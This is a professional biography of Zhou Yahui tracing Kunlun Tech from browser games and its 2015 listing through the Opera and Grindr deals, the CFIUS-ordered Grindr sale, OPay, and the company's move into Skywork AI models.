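# Zhou Yahui: a professional biography, from online games to Kunlun Tech's AI business

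## Education, first companies and the founding of Kunlun Tech, 1999 to 2015

Zhou Yahui (周亚辉, born 1977) is a Chinese internet entrepreneur and investor. In 2008 he founded Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维), a Beijing company that began with online games, and in 2015 he took it public on ChiNext, the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's board for growth companies. Kunlun Tech later bought the Norwegian browser maker Opera and the dating app Grindr, and in the 2020s it put artificial intelligence ahead of its other businesses. In 2025, 7.72 billion of its 8.20 billion yuan in revenue came from outside China, according to its annual report summary (昆仑万维, 2026).

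Zhou is chairman and chief executive of Skywork AI (天工, Tiangong), the subsidiary that builds Kunlun Tech's AI models. He has also been executive chairman of Opera since October 2025, after nine years as its chairman and chief executive, according to the company's official biography, *James Yahui Zhou*. A Duke Kunshan University profile also lists him as chairman of OPay, an African payments company, and founder of the investment firm Kunlun Capital.

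### Controlling a company and chairing it

Fang Han is Kunlun Tech's chairman and chief executive. Some press reports still give Zhou that title, which he held from March 2011 until he resigned in April 2020. Zhou signed for the accounts as the person in charge of the company in 昆仑万维's *2017 年半年度报告* (2017), the half-year report for 2017, and Fang Han did so in its *2024 年年度报告* (2025), the annual report for 2024.

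Zhou remains Kunlun Tech's controlling shareholder, meaning he holds enough shares to decide its shareholder votes, though he has not sat on its board since May 2021. Shareholders of a Chinese listed company elect its directors, who choose the chairman and appoint the managers, so a controlling shareholder can settle who runs the company without holding any office in it. Zhou runs Skywork AI, which belongs to a group run by Fang Han, and Zhou's votes carry the most weight in electing the board above Fang Han.

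### Tsinghua, an animation website and two jobs

Zhou earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1999 and a master's in optical engineering there in 2006. Both degrees were from the Department of Precision Instruments, according to Duke Kunshan University. Between the two degrees, he worked for a time on a company that failed.

That company, Beijing Huoshen Technology, ran a website called Huoshen (火神, "fire god", or Vulcan Net in English), where people, many of them students at the university, uploaded their own animations. According to the common account, Tsinghua funded the site, which closed in 2004 because it did not make money. Some sources say Huoshen began in 1999, the year of Zhou's first degree, while Opera lists Zhou as the company's general manager from September 2000 to January 2004. Both could be right if the website came before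 the company. Opera's dates are safer to rely on because Opera is listed in the United States and publishes them for its investors.

Opera's list has no job for the next 22 months. In November 2005, before finishing his master's degree, Zhou became the executive in charge of new business development at Qianxiang (千橡). The company later listed in New York as Renren, the name of its social network, and has been called Moatable since June 2023. Zhou stayed for sixteen months. In March 2007 he became general manager of another Beijing internet company, JiNaiTe, and he left a year later, in the month he started his own company.

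### How the games business made money

Kunlun Tech was established on 27 March 2008, according to *中国国际金融有限公司关于北京昆仑万维科技股份有限公司股票上市保荐书*, the letter in which the investment bank CICC (中金公司) sponsored the company's listing. Zhou was executive director and general manager for the first three years. In 2011 the company converted from a limited company into a joint-stock company, the form it needed for a listing, and Zhou became chairman. It also received a net 220 million yuan from financing that year. Most of this probably came from venture funds, since several were shareholders before the listing.

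The first product was the browser game. Most online games in China at the time required players to download and install a large program. A browser game opened in a web page, so a person who clicked on an advertisement could be playing within a minute or so. The games were free to start, but players could use real money to buy a virtual currency, which they exchanged for equipment, stronger characters or faster progress. Kunlun Tech's registered business included issuing such currency. Most players of this type of game never pay, so the operator depends on revenue from the minority who do.

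Kunlun Tech developed some of its games itself and licensed others from outside developers. Its own were mostly strategy and role-playing games with Chinese historical or martial-arts settings, such as *三国风云* (set in the Three Kingdoms period) and *武侠风云*. The licensed games included *仙境传说*, the Chinese edition of the Korean game *Ragnarok Online*. *昆仑万维（300418）* (邱, 2015), a stockbroker's note that draws on the prospectus, also describes the company's in-house tools, including Kunlun WebX, which converted client games to run in a browser without heavy rewriting. This let the company offer more games to people who would never have installed a client.

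Kunlun Tech stood out for selling its games abroad. It began building an overseas team in 2009, its second year. A publishing centre at headquarters supplied the games, and subsidiaries in each market ran them. By the time of the listing, it was publishing in more than ten languages. TechNode (2014), citing the company's listing application, reported that it had opened offices in Japan, Hong Kong, South Korea, Malaysia, Taiwan, the United States and Europe. Selling abroad was attractive because a finished game costs little to offer in another country, apart from translation, local staff and advertising.

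Kunlun Tech spent more on advertising and other selling costs than on providing its services. The 2013 accounts that 邱 reproduces show revenue of 1,510 million yuan, of which the company spent 430 million directly on providing its services and 601 million, about 40% of revenue, on selling. These proportions fit a company whose main skill is finding players and getting them to pay, with game design as one input among several. That skill does not depend on games, which may help explain why Zhou later felt able to apply it to browsers, dating and short video.

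### From the browser to the phone

Kunlun Tech started its mobile games business in 2012, according to the company's own timeline, *About Us*. By the time of its listing application, mobile games brought in 48.5% of its games revenue. The research firm Analysys ranked Kunlun Tech fifth among China's mobile game publishers for 2013, with about 11% of the market. In the last quarter of 2013, the company ranked second in South Korea by player spending on Apple's app store and seventh on Google's.

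Much of this growth came from games licensed from other developers. The broker's note lists six licensed mobile titles and one that Kunlun Tech had developed itself, and according to the company's timeline, it began to concentrate on in-house mobile development only in 2015. Kunlun Tech planned to spend 509 million yuan of the money from its listing on licensing mobile games and 408 million on developing them. For browser games, it set aside 194 million for development and 40 million for licences. The company had become skilled at developing browser games, but on phones it was still mainly a publisher. A publisher can grow faster than a developer, but it has to keep winning new licences, and a developer with a hit can take its next game to another publisher.

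The company also had two app stores, Brothersoft for computers and 1Mobile for Android phones, and a voice-chat service called RC. 1Mobile had 14 million monthly users in 2014, according to *游戏与互联网金融双轮驱动，平台成长路径明晰* (2015), a note on that year's results from the broker China Galaxy Securities (中国银河证券). Kunlun Tech's current account of its history mentions none of the three.

### Revenue and profit before the listing

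The figures below are in millions of yuan. Those up to June 2014 come from 中金公司, and the full-year 2014 figures come from 中国银河证券. The figures for the second half of 2014 are the full-year figures minus the first-half figures. Profit excludes one-off items.

| Period | Revenue | Net profit without one-off items | Profit as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 642 | 181 | 28% |
| 2012 | 806 | 214 | 27% |
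| 2013 | 1,510 | 247 | 16% |
| January to June 2014 | 968 | 231 | 24% |
| July to December 2014 | 966 | 90 | 9% |
| 2014, whole year | 1,934 | 321 | 17% |

Revenue tripled in three years, with the largest increase in 2013, the first full year of the mobile business. Profit grew much more slowly. By these figures, revenue in the second half of 2014 was flat compared with the first half, and profit fell by more than half. Kunlun Tech went public just afterwards, in January 2015.

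Kunlun Tech's 2013 profit is given as either 436 million yuan, the full net profit, or 247 million, which excludes one-off items. The net profit was twice the 2012 figure, but about 170 million of it was investment income. The company's investing activities also brought in more cash than they used, which fits the sale of an asset. CICC's letter contains a second table with lower figures for 2013, but 247 million is the better figure because the share-price calculation and the growth rate the company reported for 2014 are both based on it. The games business grew its profit by about 15% in 2013, and an investment gain accounted for the rest of the increase.

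TechNode reported that 79% of Kunlun Tech's revenue in the first half of 2014 came from abroad, and more than nine-tenths of that came through the company's own platform. Players downloaded many of the mobile games from Apple and Google, so "own platform" presumably covers every game that Kunlun Tech operated itself, whichever store it came from. In all of 2014, overseas revenue was 1.44 billion yuan, about three-quarters of the total. Few Chinese internet companies then depended so heavily on foreign customers. Zhou therefore had seven years of experience running an overseas business from Beijing before he bought a foreign company.

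### The listing of January 2015

In its initial public offering, Kunlun Tech sold 70 million new shares, a quarter of the enlarged company, at 20.30 yuan each. The sale raised 1,421 million yuan, roughly $230 million at the time, and left 1,330 million after fees. The company warned investors in its risk notice, *首次公开发行股票并在创业板上市投资风险特别公告* (昆仑万维, 2015), that this was 18 million yuan less than the cost of the projects it was meant to fund. Trading began on 21 January 2015.

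More than 856,000 accounts applied through the online offer, for about 130 times as many shares as were available, according to 昆仑万维's *首次公开发行股票并在创业板上市网上定价发行申购情况及中签率公告* (2015), the notice of the lottery that allotted them. This demand says little about investors' opinion of Zhou's company, because nearly everyone who could apply had reason to: the shares were sold at a large discount. The price was 23 times 2013 earnings, while three comparable listed companies traded at an average of 82 times. Chinese regulators then informally held new issues to about 23 times earnings, so everyone involved could work out the price in advance. All 137 accounts that took part in the price inquiry bid exactly 20.30 yuan, and the broker's note had printed the same figure four days before the company announced it.

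The discount meant that Kunlun Tech raised less money. 邱 put a reasonable price at 46.5 to 69.8 yuan a share, and at the bottom of that range the same shares would have raised more than twice as much. But this estimate was too high because it relied on a forecast of 2.37 billion yuan in revenue for 2014, a year that was already over, and actual revenue was 18% lower.

Neither Zhou nor any other existing shareholder sold shares in the offer. CICC names him as both controlling shareholder and actual controller, the Chinese legal term for whoever ultimately directs a company. He promised not to sell for 36 months. In each of the following two years, he would sell no more than a fifth of what he had held before the listing, and never below the offer price. Those two-year limits would apply even if he changed posts or left the company. Fang Han, a shareholder who also held a post in the company,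 agreed not to sell for twelve months.

By April 2015 the company had announced a second business, internet finance, alongside games. Zhou was also becoming known as an investor. Duke Kunshan University credits him with more than 100 investments since 2015, including the video app Musical.ly, which ByteDance later bought, and the self-driving company Pony.ai.

### "Four years" as advice to founders

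Zhou's best-known remarks from this period come from a talk to founders at an event of the venture firm IDG Capital. 闫 (2026), in *硬科技的时间差*, an interview for the magazine *China Entrepreneur*, dates the talk to more than ten years earlier and repeats two of its points. Zhou said that a person's progress depends mainly on the quantity and quality of the information they take in. He also said that founders should plan to finish the fight within four years, because the world changes too fast for longer plans, and that failing fast is not a bad thing if they cannot. He made an exception for an especially good project that deserves everything a founder has.

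The website ran the interview in a promotional column, so its report that applause interrupted the talk more than twenty times may be exaggerated. Zhou's advice fits his own record fairly well. Huoshen lasted three years and four months, and he then left Renren after sixteen months and JiNaiTe after twelve. Kunlun Tech is a less clear case. It took almost seven years to reach the stock market, well past his limit, but by the end of 2011, when it was less than four years old, it was earning 181 million yuan a year. Zhou met his own deadline if "finishing the fight" means having a business that plainly works, but if it means a listing or a sale, Kunlun Tech was the exception he allowed for.

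## Buying Opera and Grindr, building OPay, and leaving the chairmanship, 2016 to 2021

In January 2016, a year after its listing, Kunlun Tech bought 60% of the American gay dating app Grindr for $93 million. The following month it joined a $1.2 billion bid for Opera. These were large sums for a company that had earned about $52 million in 2014, before one-off items. But both products suited its experience of selling abroad and, unlike a newly licensed game, already had millions of users and a known name.

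### The bid for Opera

A group of Chinese investors led by Kunlun Tech and the security software company Qihoo 360 offered $8.31 a share for the whole of Opera Software ASA, but the bid failed because it did not get regulatory approval. Reuters reported at the time that the problem lay in the United States, though some accounts blame Norwegian regulators. Reuters is probably right, because the same group bought a large part of the same Norwegian company once the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had cleared the deal. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for risks to national security, and it can review a sale between two foreign companies if the business being sold has operations in the United States.

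On 18 July 2016, Opera Software announced that it would sell the group its browsers, its privacy and performance apps and the Opera brand for $600 million, half the original bid. Opera Software kept its other businesses and later renamed itself Otello. CFIUS cleared the sale on 31 October, and the group completed it on 4 November. Kunlun Tech held the largest share in the group, 48%, and Zhou became chairman and chief executive of the new Opera.

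### Opera under Zhou

Opera's browsers are free to use. Search companies pay Opera to be included in them, and advertisers pay to appear in Opera's products and, through Opera, in other companies' apps and websites. Opera's income therefore depends on how many people use its browsers and where they live, since advertisers pay more to reach people in richer countries.

Under Zhou, Opera added other products to its browser business. It started a news service in January 2017, an advertising platform in May 2019 and Opera GX, a browser for gamers, in June 2019. In January 2021 it paid $10 million for the company behind GameMaker, a tool for building games. By the end of 2025, GX had 34 million monthly users out of about 258 million for all Opera browsers, according to Opera's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to American regulators.

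Opera listed on Nasdaq on 27 July 2018, less than two years after the purchase, and raised about $115 million. Kunlun Tech's stake passed 50% in 2021 and was 68.0% in March 2026. Because it holds a majority stake, Kunlun Tech counts all of Opera's revenue as its own. Opera's 2025 revenue was roughly 4.4 billion yuan, more than half of Kunlun Tech's total.

Opera (2026) reported in February that, in dollars, that revenue was $614.8 million, 28% more than in 2024. Duke Kunshan University's profile of Zhou puts Opera's annual revenue above $1 billion, which is too high even for 2026. In August, Opera (2026) forecast revenue of $734 million to $742 million for the full year and $181 million to $183 million for the third quarter. The third-quarter results, which Opera (2026) published in November, were at the top end of the forecast.

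Part of the growth comes from reselling advertising space, which Opera buys from other companies and sells to its own advertisers alongside space in its own products. It spent $205 million on this in 2025, up from $119 million in 2024, so nearly two-thirds of the extra revenue went on buying more space. Revenue minus that cost grew by about 13%.

Even so, Opera has been a good purchase. Its operating profit in 2025 was $90.1 million, about 15% of what the group paid for the business. It also pays an annual dividend of $0.80 a share, or about $49 million to Kunlun Tech at its present holding.

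Consumer lending went much worse. From 2018, Opera helped build two loan apps in Kenya, OKash and Opesa. In January 2020, Hindenburg Research, a short seller betting against Opera's shares, accused the company of charging interest of up to 876% a year through its lending apps. Critics also accused the Kenyan apps of shaming borrowers who fell behind and of abusing their privacy. Opera disputed Hindenburg's report, but it gave up majority ownership of the lending business that August and sold the rest of its stake in March 2022.

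From August 2020, Zhou shared the job of chief executive with Lin Song, who had worked at Opera since 2002. On 10 October 2025, Opera (2025) announced that Zhou had decided to step down as co-chief executive and that Song would be sole chief executive. Zhou is now executive chairman, and in that role he guides Opera's strategy, oversees its major investments, regularly reviews its results and decides how to divide money and staff among its businesses.

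### Grindr: two purchases and a forced sale

Grindr's founder, Joel Simkhai, stayed in charge after Kunlun Tech bought its first stake in Grindr. In January 2018 the company paid $152 million for the remaining 40%, Simkhai left, and Zhou became interim chief executive. By November, Grindr had a president, Scott Chen. The last column of the table shows the valuation of Grindr that each price implied.

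| Date | Transaction | Price | Implied value of all of Grindr |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Kunlun Tech buys 60% | $93 million | $155 million |
| January 2018 | Kunlun Tech buys the remaining 40% | $152 million | $380 million |
| March 2020 (announced) | Kunlun Tech sells 98.59% | $608.5 million | $617 million |

Kunlun Tech spent $245 million in all on its Grindr stake and sold it for about two and a half times as much, a gain of roughly $364 million before taxes and costs. If the money arrived in mid-2020, the return was about 32% a year. Grindr's managers and core employees kept the other 1.41%. The app had grown from an average of more than 5 million monthly users in 2014 to about 13 million in late 2020.

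In August 2018, Kunlun Tech's board approved a stock market listing for Grindr. By March 2019, CFIUS had told Kunlun Tech that Chinese ownership of the app was a risk to national security, and the company dropped the listing and began looking for a buyer. In May it agreed with CFIUS to sell Grindr by the end of June 2020.

Kunlun Tech had submitted neither of its Grindr purchases to CFIUS, according to Reuters. Companies could generally choose whether to submit a deal at the time, but CFIUS could challenge one it had not cleared, even years later. Kunlun Tech should have known the risk, because the Opera bid had run into trouble with American approval in the same year as the first Grindr purchase. The smaller Opera deal went ahead only after CFIUS had cleared it.

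The American security concern was that Grindr records its users' locations, messages and, if they choose to share it, HIV status. A foreign government could use this information to blackmail officials or soldiers, or to work out where they live and serve. Chinese law can require companies to help the state's intelligence services, so Kunlun Tech might have been unable to refuse a request for the data, even if it had no wish to misuse it.

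CFIUS does not publish its reasons, so its specific concern is known only from press reports. In May 2019, Reuters reported, citing former employees, that Kunlun Tech had given some engineers in Beijing access to the personal information of millions of Americans in early 2018, including private messages and HIV status. Reuters found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. Zhou had become Grindr's interim chief executive in January 2018, so by this account the access began under his management, whether or not he approved it.

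Grindr said in 2018 that it had never given user data to the Chinese government and did not intend to. That April, after Norwegian researchers found it was sharing users' HIV status with outside companies, Grindr said it had never sold personally identifiable information. It said the companies it worked with were under strict contracts to protect users' privacy.

These replies described Grindr's past conduct, but CFIUS was judging what a Chinese owner might do later. A clean record could not settle that question, and the reported access from Beijing made the company's assurances harder to rely on. A better objection to the order is that Chinese ownership was only one way for Grindr's data to leak. According to reports published in 2022, an advertising network had been selling Grindr users' location data since 2017, and a foreign government could presumably have bought it whoever owned the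 app. Grindr cut back its sharing with advertisers in 2020. The sale of Grindr still removed a real risk, because the engineers in Beijing could reportedly read private messages, whereas the network was selling locations.

The buyer was an American investor group, San Vicente Acquisition, and by the end of May 2020 Kunlun Tech had announced that the United States had approved the sale. Grindr listed in New York in November 2022 and earned $94.8 million on revenue of $440 million in 2025. That profit is about 15% of the whole company's value in the 2020 sale. Kunlun Tech made a large profit on the sale it was ordered to make, but it lost a business that kept growing.

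### OPay

Zhou had more lasting success with payments in Africa. Duke Kunshan University says he founded OPay in 2018, while WeeTracker's *OPay’s Road To USD 4 B US Listing Marks Fintech’s Rapid Rise* says Opera incubated it. Both descriptions fit, since Zhou was running Opera at the time. OPay began with ride-hailing and payments, according to BusinessDay's *OPay hires Citi, Deutsche, JPMorgan for $4bn US IPO*, and payments became its main business.

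OPay's customers use a wallet on their phones to hold money, make transfers, pay bills, save and borrow. Marketing Edge reports that the company also has agents at more than 500,000 locations in Nigeria. Agents in such networks are often shopkeepers who take cash from customers and credit their wallets, or pay out cash in return for a transfer. This lets a payments company reach people who live far from a bank branch without building branches. Marketing Edge puts OPay's Nigerian users at more than 40 million and WeeTracker at more than 50 million.

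In 2025, OPay's revenue rose 161% to $536.3 million, according to Nairametrics' *OPay swings to profit in FY2025 as revenue surges* (2026). It made an operating profit of $107.1 million after a loss of $35.1 million the year before. Customers moved $358 billion through it, more than twice the 2024 total, according to an investment document described in Brandcom's *Nigeria Accounts For 88.1% Of Opay’s Global Transaction Volume, Report Shows*. WeeTracker's figure of about $12 billion a month in mid-2025 is much lower and probably covers fewer kinds of transaction.

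OPay therefore earned about 15 cents for every $100 it processed. At that margin, a payments company needs either very high volume or a more profitable product to sell to the same customers. OPay has both, and Nairametrics names lending as one of the main reasons for its profit. Lending is riskier than processing payments because profits can look strong while loans are growing, then fall if borrowers do not repay.

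OPay earned 88.1% of its 2025 revenue in Nigeria, 9.9% in Indonesia and 1.6% in Egypt. A fall in Nigeria's currency or a change in its banking rules could therefore hurt almost the whole business.

In August 2021, SoftBank's Vision Fund led a $400 million investment that valued OPay at $2 billion. OPay has since been preparing to list in the United States at about twice that value. In December 2025 it appointed a new management team, including Lars Boilesen, a former chief executive of Opera, as co-chief executive. BusinessDay reported that OPay had also hired Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan Chase for the listing. Standard Bank, Africa's largest bank, has expressed interest in buying a stake before the listing, according to *Growing Chinese influence in African fintech*, an analysis from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

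Until OPay's shares trade, any value for the company is an estimate. Opera owns 9.5% of OPay and valued that stake at $294.6 million at the end of 2025. It based this figure on several scenarios, including a listing, a private sale and a closure, each weighted by its probability. The values it used for the whole company ranged from $0.2 billion to $6.0 billion. Changes in the estimate are included in Opera's profits. In 2025 they added $36.3 million, a third of Opera's net income, but brought in no cash.

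Kunlun Tech's shareholders have only a small interest in OPay through Opera. Kunlun Tech owns 68% of Opera, which gives it an indirect stake of about 6.5% in OPay.

### Venture investments

Zhou also invested in younger companies. Besides Musical.ly and Pony.ai, Duke Kunshan University lists among his investments Inke, a live-streaming service that went public in Hong Kong, and Qudian, an online consumer lender that went public in New York. Qudian fits the interest in internet finance that Kunlun Tech had announced in 2015.

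The university's list mixes Zhou's own investments with Kunlun Tech's. It includes Grindr, with its New York ticker symbol, although Kunlun Tech bought the app and sold it more than two years before it listed. The list is better evidence that Zhou found promising companies early than that he made money from them. ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly and the other companies' listings gave investors a chance to sell, but Zhou's returns depend on what he paid and when he sold.

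### Leaving the chairmanship

On 13 April 2020, Kunlun Tech announced that Zhou was resigning as chairman because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so that he could concentrate on OPay. This was a plausible reason to leave, since OPay was two years old and growing in markets far from Beijing. Zhou stayed on Kunlun Tech's board for another thirteen months and kept his posts at Opera, which suggests that the CFIUS case had not forced him out, although his resignation was announced five weeks after the sale of Grindr.

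Wang Liwei replaced Zhou as chairman, and Jin Tian took over in July 2020. Opera's annual report still lists Jin as Kunlun Tech's chairman, although Fang Han now holds the post. Zhou left the board in May 2021 and then held no office at Kunlun Tech.

He kept control through his shares. He had transferred shares then worth about $1.1 billion in September 2016, but in March 2026 he still controlled 26.7% of Kunlun Tech's votes. He owned 11.6% of the company directly. The other 15.1% belonged to Beijing Yingrui, a partnership in which he had a 54.8% interest. As its general partner, he alone decided how it voted.

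Just over a quarter of the votes can be enough to control Kunlun Tech when the other shareholders are divided or do not vote. Zhou's votes also give him control of Opera, because Kunlun Tech holds 68% of Opera's shares. His own economic interest in Opera through Kunlun Tech is at most 18%. Jin and another Kunlun Tech executive, Qian Xiaoling, sit with Zhou on Opera's seven-member board, where only three directors are independent. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors but makes an exception for companies with a controlling shareholder. In its annual report, Opera warns other investors that Zhou's interests may differ from theirs.

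## The turn to AI and Zhou's return to management, 2022 to 2024

Kunlun Tech turned to AI in 2022 and 2023, after Zhou had left its board and before he took charge of Skywork AI in late 2025. The company's directors and managers formally made the decisions, and it is hard to tell from outside how much Zhou influenced those decisions as controlling shareholder.

### When "All in AGI and AIGC" began

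Kunlun Tech turned to AI in 2022 and adopted its full AI strategy in 2023, so sources date the strategy to either year. Its corporate timeline puts "ALL in AIGC" (AI-generated content) in 2022, when the company started research on language, image and video models. A separate, later entry, "All in AGI and AIGC", adds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The company was using this longer slogan by October 2023, when it explained its research spending in 昆仑万维's *2023 年第三季度报告* (2023), its third-quarter report.

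On 15 December 2022, Kunlun Tech released five AI projects, including a Chinese model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3, a chatbot based on it and a music generator. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT only two weeks earlier, so work on the projects must have begun before the rush into AI that followed. Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维) traces its interest in large models to 2020 in its annual report for 2023, *2023 年年度报告* (2024). Only the company's own account supports that date, but its music laboratory released AI-composed songs on Spotify and QQ Music in 2022.

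### A partner, new hardware and a question from the exchange

In early March 2023, Kunlun Tech announced that it would release a product like ChatGPT that year, and the Shenzhen Stock Exchange asked for details. The company replied on 16 March that its AI businesses had earned no revenue and were unlikely to affect its finances much in 2023, according to Liao's *China’s Kunlun Tech Invests USD44 Million to Develop ChatGPT-Like Product* (2023). The company also said it would develop the product with Singularity AI (奇点智源), a Beijing company that built large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT.

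Under the partnership, Singularity would own the intellectual property in the ChatGPT rival that Kunlun Tech had promised its shareholders. Kunlun Tech would receive half the net profit from selling the product.

On 21 March, Kunlun Tech said it had invested $44 million in hardware for the product. Its shares rose 8.3% that day to 30.10 yuan, more than double their price at the start of the year. Tang (2023) reported in *Kunlun Tech to Spend USD560 Million to Acquire, Increase Capital of LLM* that they had reached 55.68 yuan by 15 June, up 286% for the year. Three months earlier, the company had told the exchange that AI had earned nothing. With about 1.2 billion shares outstanding, the year's rise added roughly $7 billion to its market value.

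### Buying Singularity AI

Kunlun Tech announced on 14 June 2023 that it would buy its partner through Star Group Interactive, a Cayman Islands company that published games and ran StarMaker, an app for singing karaoke with others online. Kunlun Tech owned 80% of Star Group through two subsidiaries, and Happy Entertainment Limited owned the other 20%.

The appraisal firm 中天华 valued Star Group at $480 million as of 31 March, based mainly on forecasts of its future cash flow. That was about 14 times its 2022 profit. The firm's report, *Star Group Interactive Inc.股东拟进行股权置换所涉及Star Group Interactive Inc.股东全部权益价值资产评估报告* (2023), also names Zhou as Star Group's actual controller.

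The deal had two steps. First, Star Group would issue $160 million of new shares to Singularity's two shareholders in exchange for all of Singularity. Then Kunlun Group Limited, a wholly owned subsidiary of Kunlun Tech, would invest $400 million in Star Group for more new shares. The table shows how each step would change Star Group's ownership. The opening stakes come from the appraisal, and the later ones are calculated from the agreed prices.

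| Owner of Star Group | Before the deal | After the share swap | After the $400 million injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlun Tech, through subsidiaries | 80.0% | 60.0% | 75.4% |
| Happy Entertainment | 20.0% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| Singularity's sellers | none | 25.0% | 15.4% |
| Implied value of Star Group | $480 million | $640 million | $1,040 million |

Press reports gave different stakes partly because they described different steps. Notrice (2023), in *Kunlun Tech's Subsidiary to Acquire the Entire Equity of Singularity AI*, reported the sellers' 25% stake after the swap, while Tang reported the 15.4% they would hold after the injection. Zhao, in *Kunlun Tech to take over AI firm Singularity*, mistakenly wrote that Kunlun Tech would receive 25% of Singularity, when Star Group was buying the whole company.

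The purchase price was also lower than the $560 million in Tang's headline. The sellers received shares worth $160 million, and the other $400 million was money Kunlun Tech planned to put into its own subsidiary.

Neither Tang nor Notrice named the two sellers, so it is unclear whether either had ties to Zhou. Any ties would matter because the company he controlled set the price. Star Group paid more than 250 times Singularity's 2022 revenue of 4.2 million yuan. Singularity had lost 10.9 million yuan that year, and it lost another 23.7 million in the first quarter of 2023.

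Almost all of Singularity's price of about 1.1 billion yuan was goodwill, the amount by which the price paid for a business exceeds its identifiable net assets. Kunlun Tech's total goodwill rose by 1.18 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2023, which the company attributed mainly to Singularity.

Kunlun Tech gained a team of researchers and ownership of the model it had been developing with them. It also no longer had to share the profits under the March agreement. Its share price had nearly quadrupled on the promise of this product, so leaving the technology under another company's control would have been a serious risk. That risk helps explain the price it paid, though it also gave the sellers a strong bargaining position.

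### The Skywork models

Kunlun Tech opened its language model to test users in April 2023. Press reports at the time called it Tiangong 3.5 or SkyWork 3.5, but the company's annual report calls it Tiangong 1.0. Tiangong 3.0 came out a year later. The annual report describes the first model as Kunlun Tech's own work, although the company had developed it jointly with Singularity.

The first version combined a general language model with a second model that used human feedback to improve its answers. Each had on the order of 100 billion parameters, the numerical values adjusted during training. Kunlun Tech said it had selected 3 trillion words of training data from a much larger collection, paying particular attention to the quality of the Chinese text.

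In September 2023, Kunlun Tech reported that its model had answered 80% of the questions correctly on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics. It compared this with 57.1% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 56.8% for Meta's LLaMA2-70B. The company described its model's reasoning as world-leading, although the score was below the 92% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 that March. The result was still good for a company that had released its first language model nine months earlier.

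On 23 August, the company began accepting applications to test an AI search engine. It used the language model to rewrite the user's question, find and rank relevant pages, and write an answer with links to its sources. Pandaily's *Kunlun Tech Launches “SkyWork AI Search”* explains that a conventional search engine matches keywords and returns a list of pages. Kunlun Tech's engine could also search English pages for a question in Chinese. The company called it China's first AI search product.

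On 30 October, Kunlun Tech released Skywork-13B, a family of smaller models that anyone could download. The licence allowed commercial use without further permission. The company also published 600 gigabytes of the Chinese text used in training, about 150 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The text was useful to other developers because a model's training data is often harder to obtain than the model itself.

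Kunlun Tech opened its main Skywork model to the general public on 3 November, after completing the registration that China requires for generative AI services. In December, the company added SkyAgents, a tool for building AI assistants without programming.

Version 2.0 followed in February 2024 with a "mixture of experts" design. Such a model contains many smaller networks and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. This makes it cheaper to train and run than an ordinary model of the same size. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2024, used the same design and had 400 billion parameters. Kunlun Tech said it was 20% better than version 2.0 in technical knowledge and more than 30% better in mathematics and programming.

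SkyMusic, a model that generated songs up to 80 seconds long, came out the same day. A user supplied a title and lyrics and chose a reference song for the style, and the model produced the music and the singing together. Music was a natural choice for Kunlun, which already owned the karaoke app StarMaker. In 2023, StarMaker had introduced a related feature that recorded a user singing for ten seconds and generated a full song in that person's voice.

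### Yan Shuicheng and the computing budget

In September 2023, Kunlun Tech hired Yan Shuicheng (颜水成), a well-known AI researcher, from the Singapore internet company Sea. Yan became co-chief executive of Skywork AI and head of 2050 Research, a new institute for longer-term work, according to the broker's report *天工 AI 搜索* (冯, 2024). The annual report presents the hire as evidence that Kunlun Tech could attract leading scientists. By the end of 2023, the company had more than 1,500 research and development staff.

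It is unclear whether Yan is still with the company. The page for Kunlun Tech's institute, *2050 RESEARCH*, lists papers from 2024 with Yan as an author. In March 2026, Cheng Yu (成宇), a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, presented the company's new models as its chief scientist, according to 李 (2026) in *2026中关村论坛*. That post is different from both of Yan's, so Cheng's appearance does not show that Yan has left.

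Research also required many chips. By the end of September 2023, Kunlun Tech had received about 6,000 chips, bought or rented, and another 3,000 were on the way. It expected its existing capacity to meet its needs for one to two years, except for video generation. It was also taking control of a small AI chip company.

Part of the money came from a new loan by an individual shareholder, whom Kunlun Tech did not name in its third-quarter 2023 report. The company gave the loan as the main reason its "other payables", a category of short-term debt, rose by 468 million yuan in the first nine months of that year.

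The company spent 970 million yuan on research and development in 2023. Its net profit rose 9% to 1.26 billion yuan, but profit without one-off items fell 43% to 660 million. Even this lower figure depended heavily on investments, because Kunlun Tech counts gains at its investment subsidiaries as part of its normal business. These subsidiaries recorded gains of 624 million yuan that year as their holdings rose in value. That amount is before deducting tax and outside owners' share, so it cannot simply be subtracted from the profit. But Kunlun Tech's operating businesses clearly earned much less than its reported net profit.

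### Was the company following a fashion?

Critics see Kunlun Tech as an ageing games company that adopts whatever is popular with investors. *昆仑万维用AI“以旧换新”* (2026), a column contributed to 钛媒体, argues that the company is shedding outdated businesses and presenting itself as a purer AI company, as part of its long-standing habit of catching industry trends.

Kunlun Tech's revenue fell 2% in 2022 and its net profit fell by about a quarter, so it needed a new source of growth. Revenue at Star Group, the future home of its AI business, fell 25% that year. Kunlun Tech had announced a move into internet finance in 2015, when that was popular, and its 2023 annual report still described Opera as a "metaverse" platform. By March 2023, Star Group owned the web address chatgpt.cn, which it had recorded in its accounts at a cost of 5.68 million yuan. It had recorded skywork.cn, which matched its own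 model's name, at 40,000 yuan.

In its third-quarter report, Kunlun Tech said it planned to sell its stake in a new-energy company, 绿钒新能源, to concentrate on AI and ease outside concern about its many businesses. It also promised not to make any more controlling or long-term investments outside AI, except for minority stakes bought through Kunlun Fund, an investment partnership in which the company has an interest. This was a large exception, since the fund had continued to invest in medicine and other unrelated fields.

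On 21 September 2023, Zhou and his partnership, Beijing Yingrui, promised not to sell any Kunlun Tech shares for three years. Together they held 27.5% of the company. The pledge prevented Zhou from selling to profit from the rise in the share price, which someone merely exploiting the fashion for AI would want to do. He may have given up little, however, because he needed most of those shares to keep control.

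The charge of following fashion fairly describes Kunlun Tech's habits, but it does not explain the whole AI programme. The company started work on AI before ChatGPT appeared, later built and released its own models, and kept spending after the excitement of early 2023. Its research and development costs rose another 59.5% in 2024, to 1.54 billion yuan, although the company made a loss that year, according to 昆仑万维.

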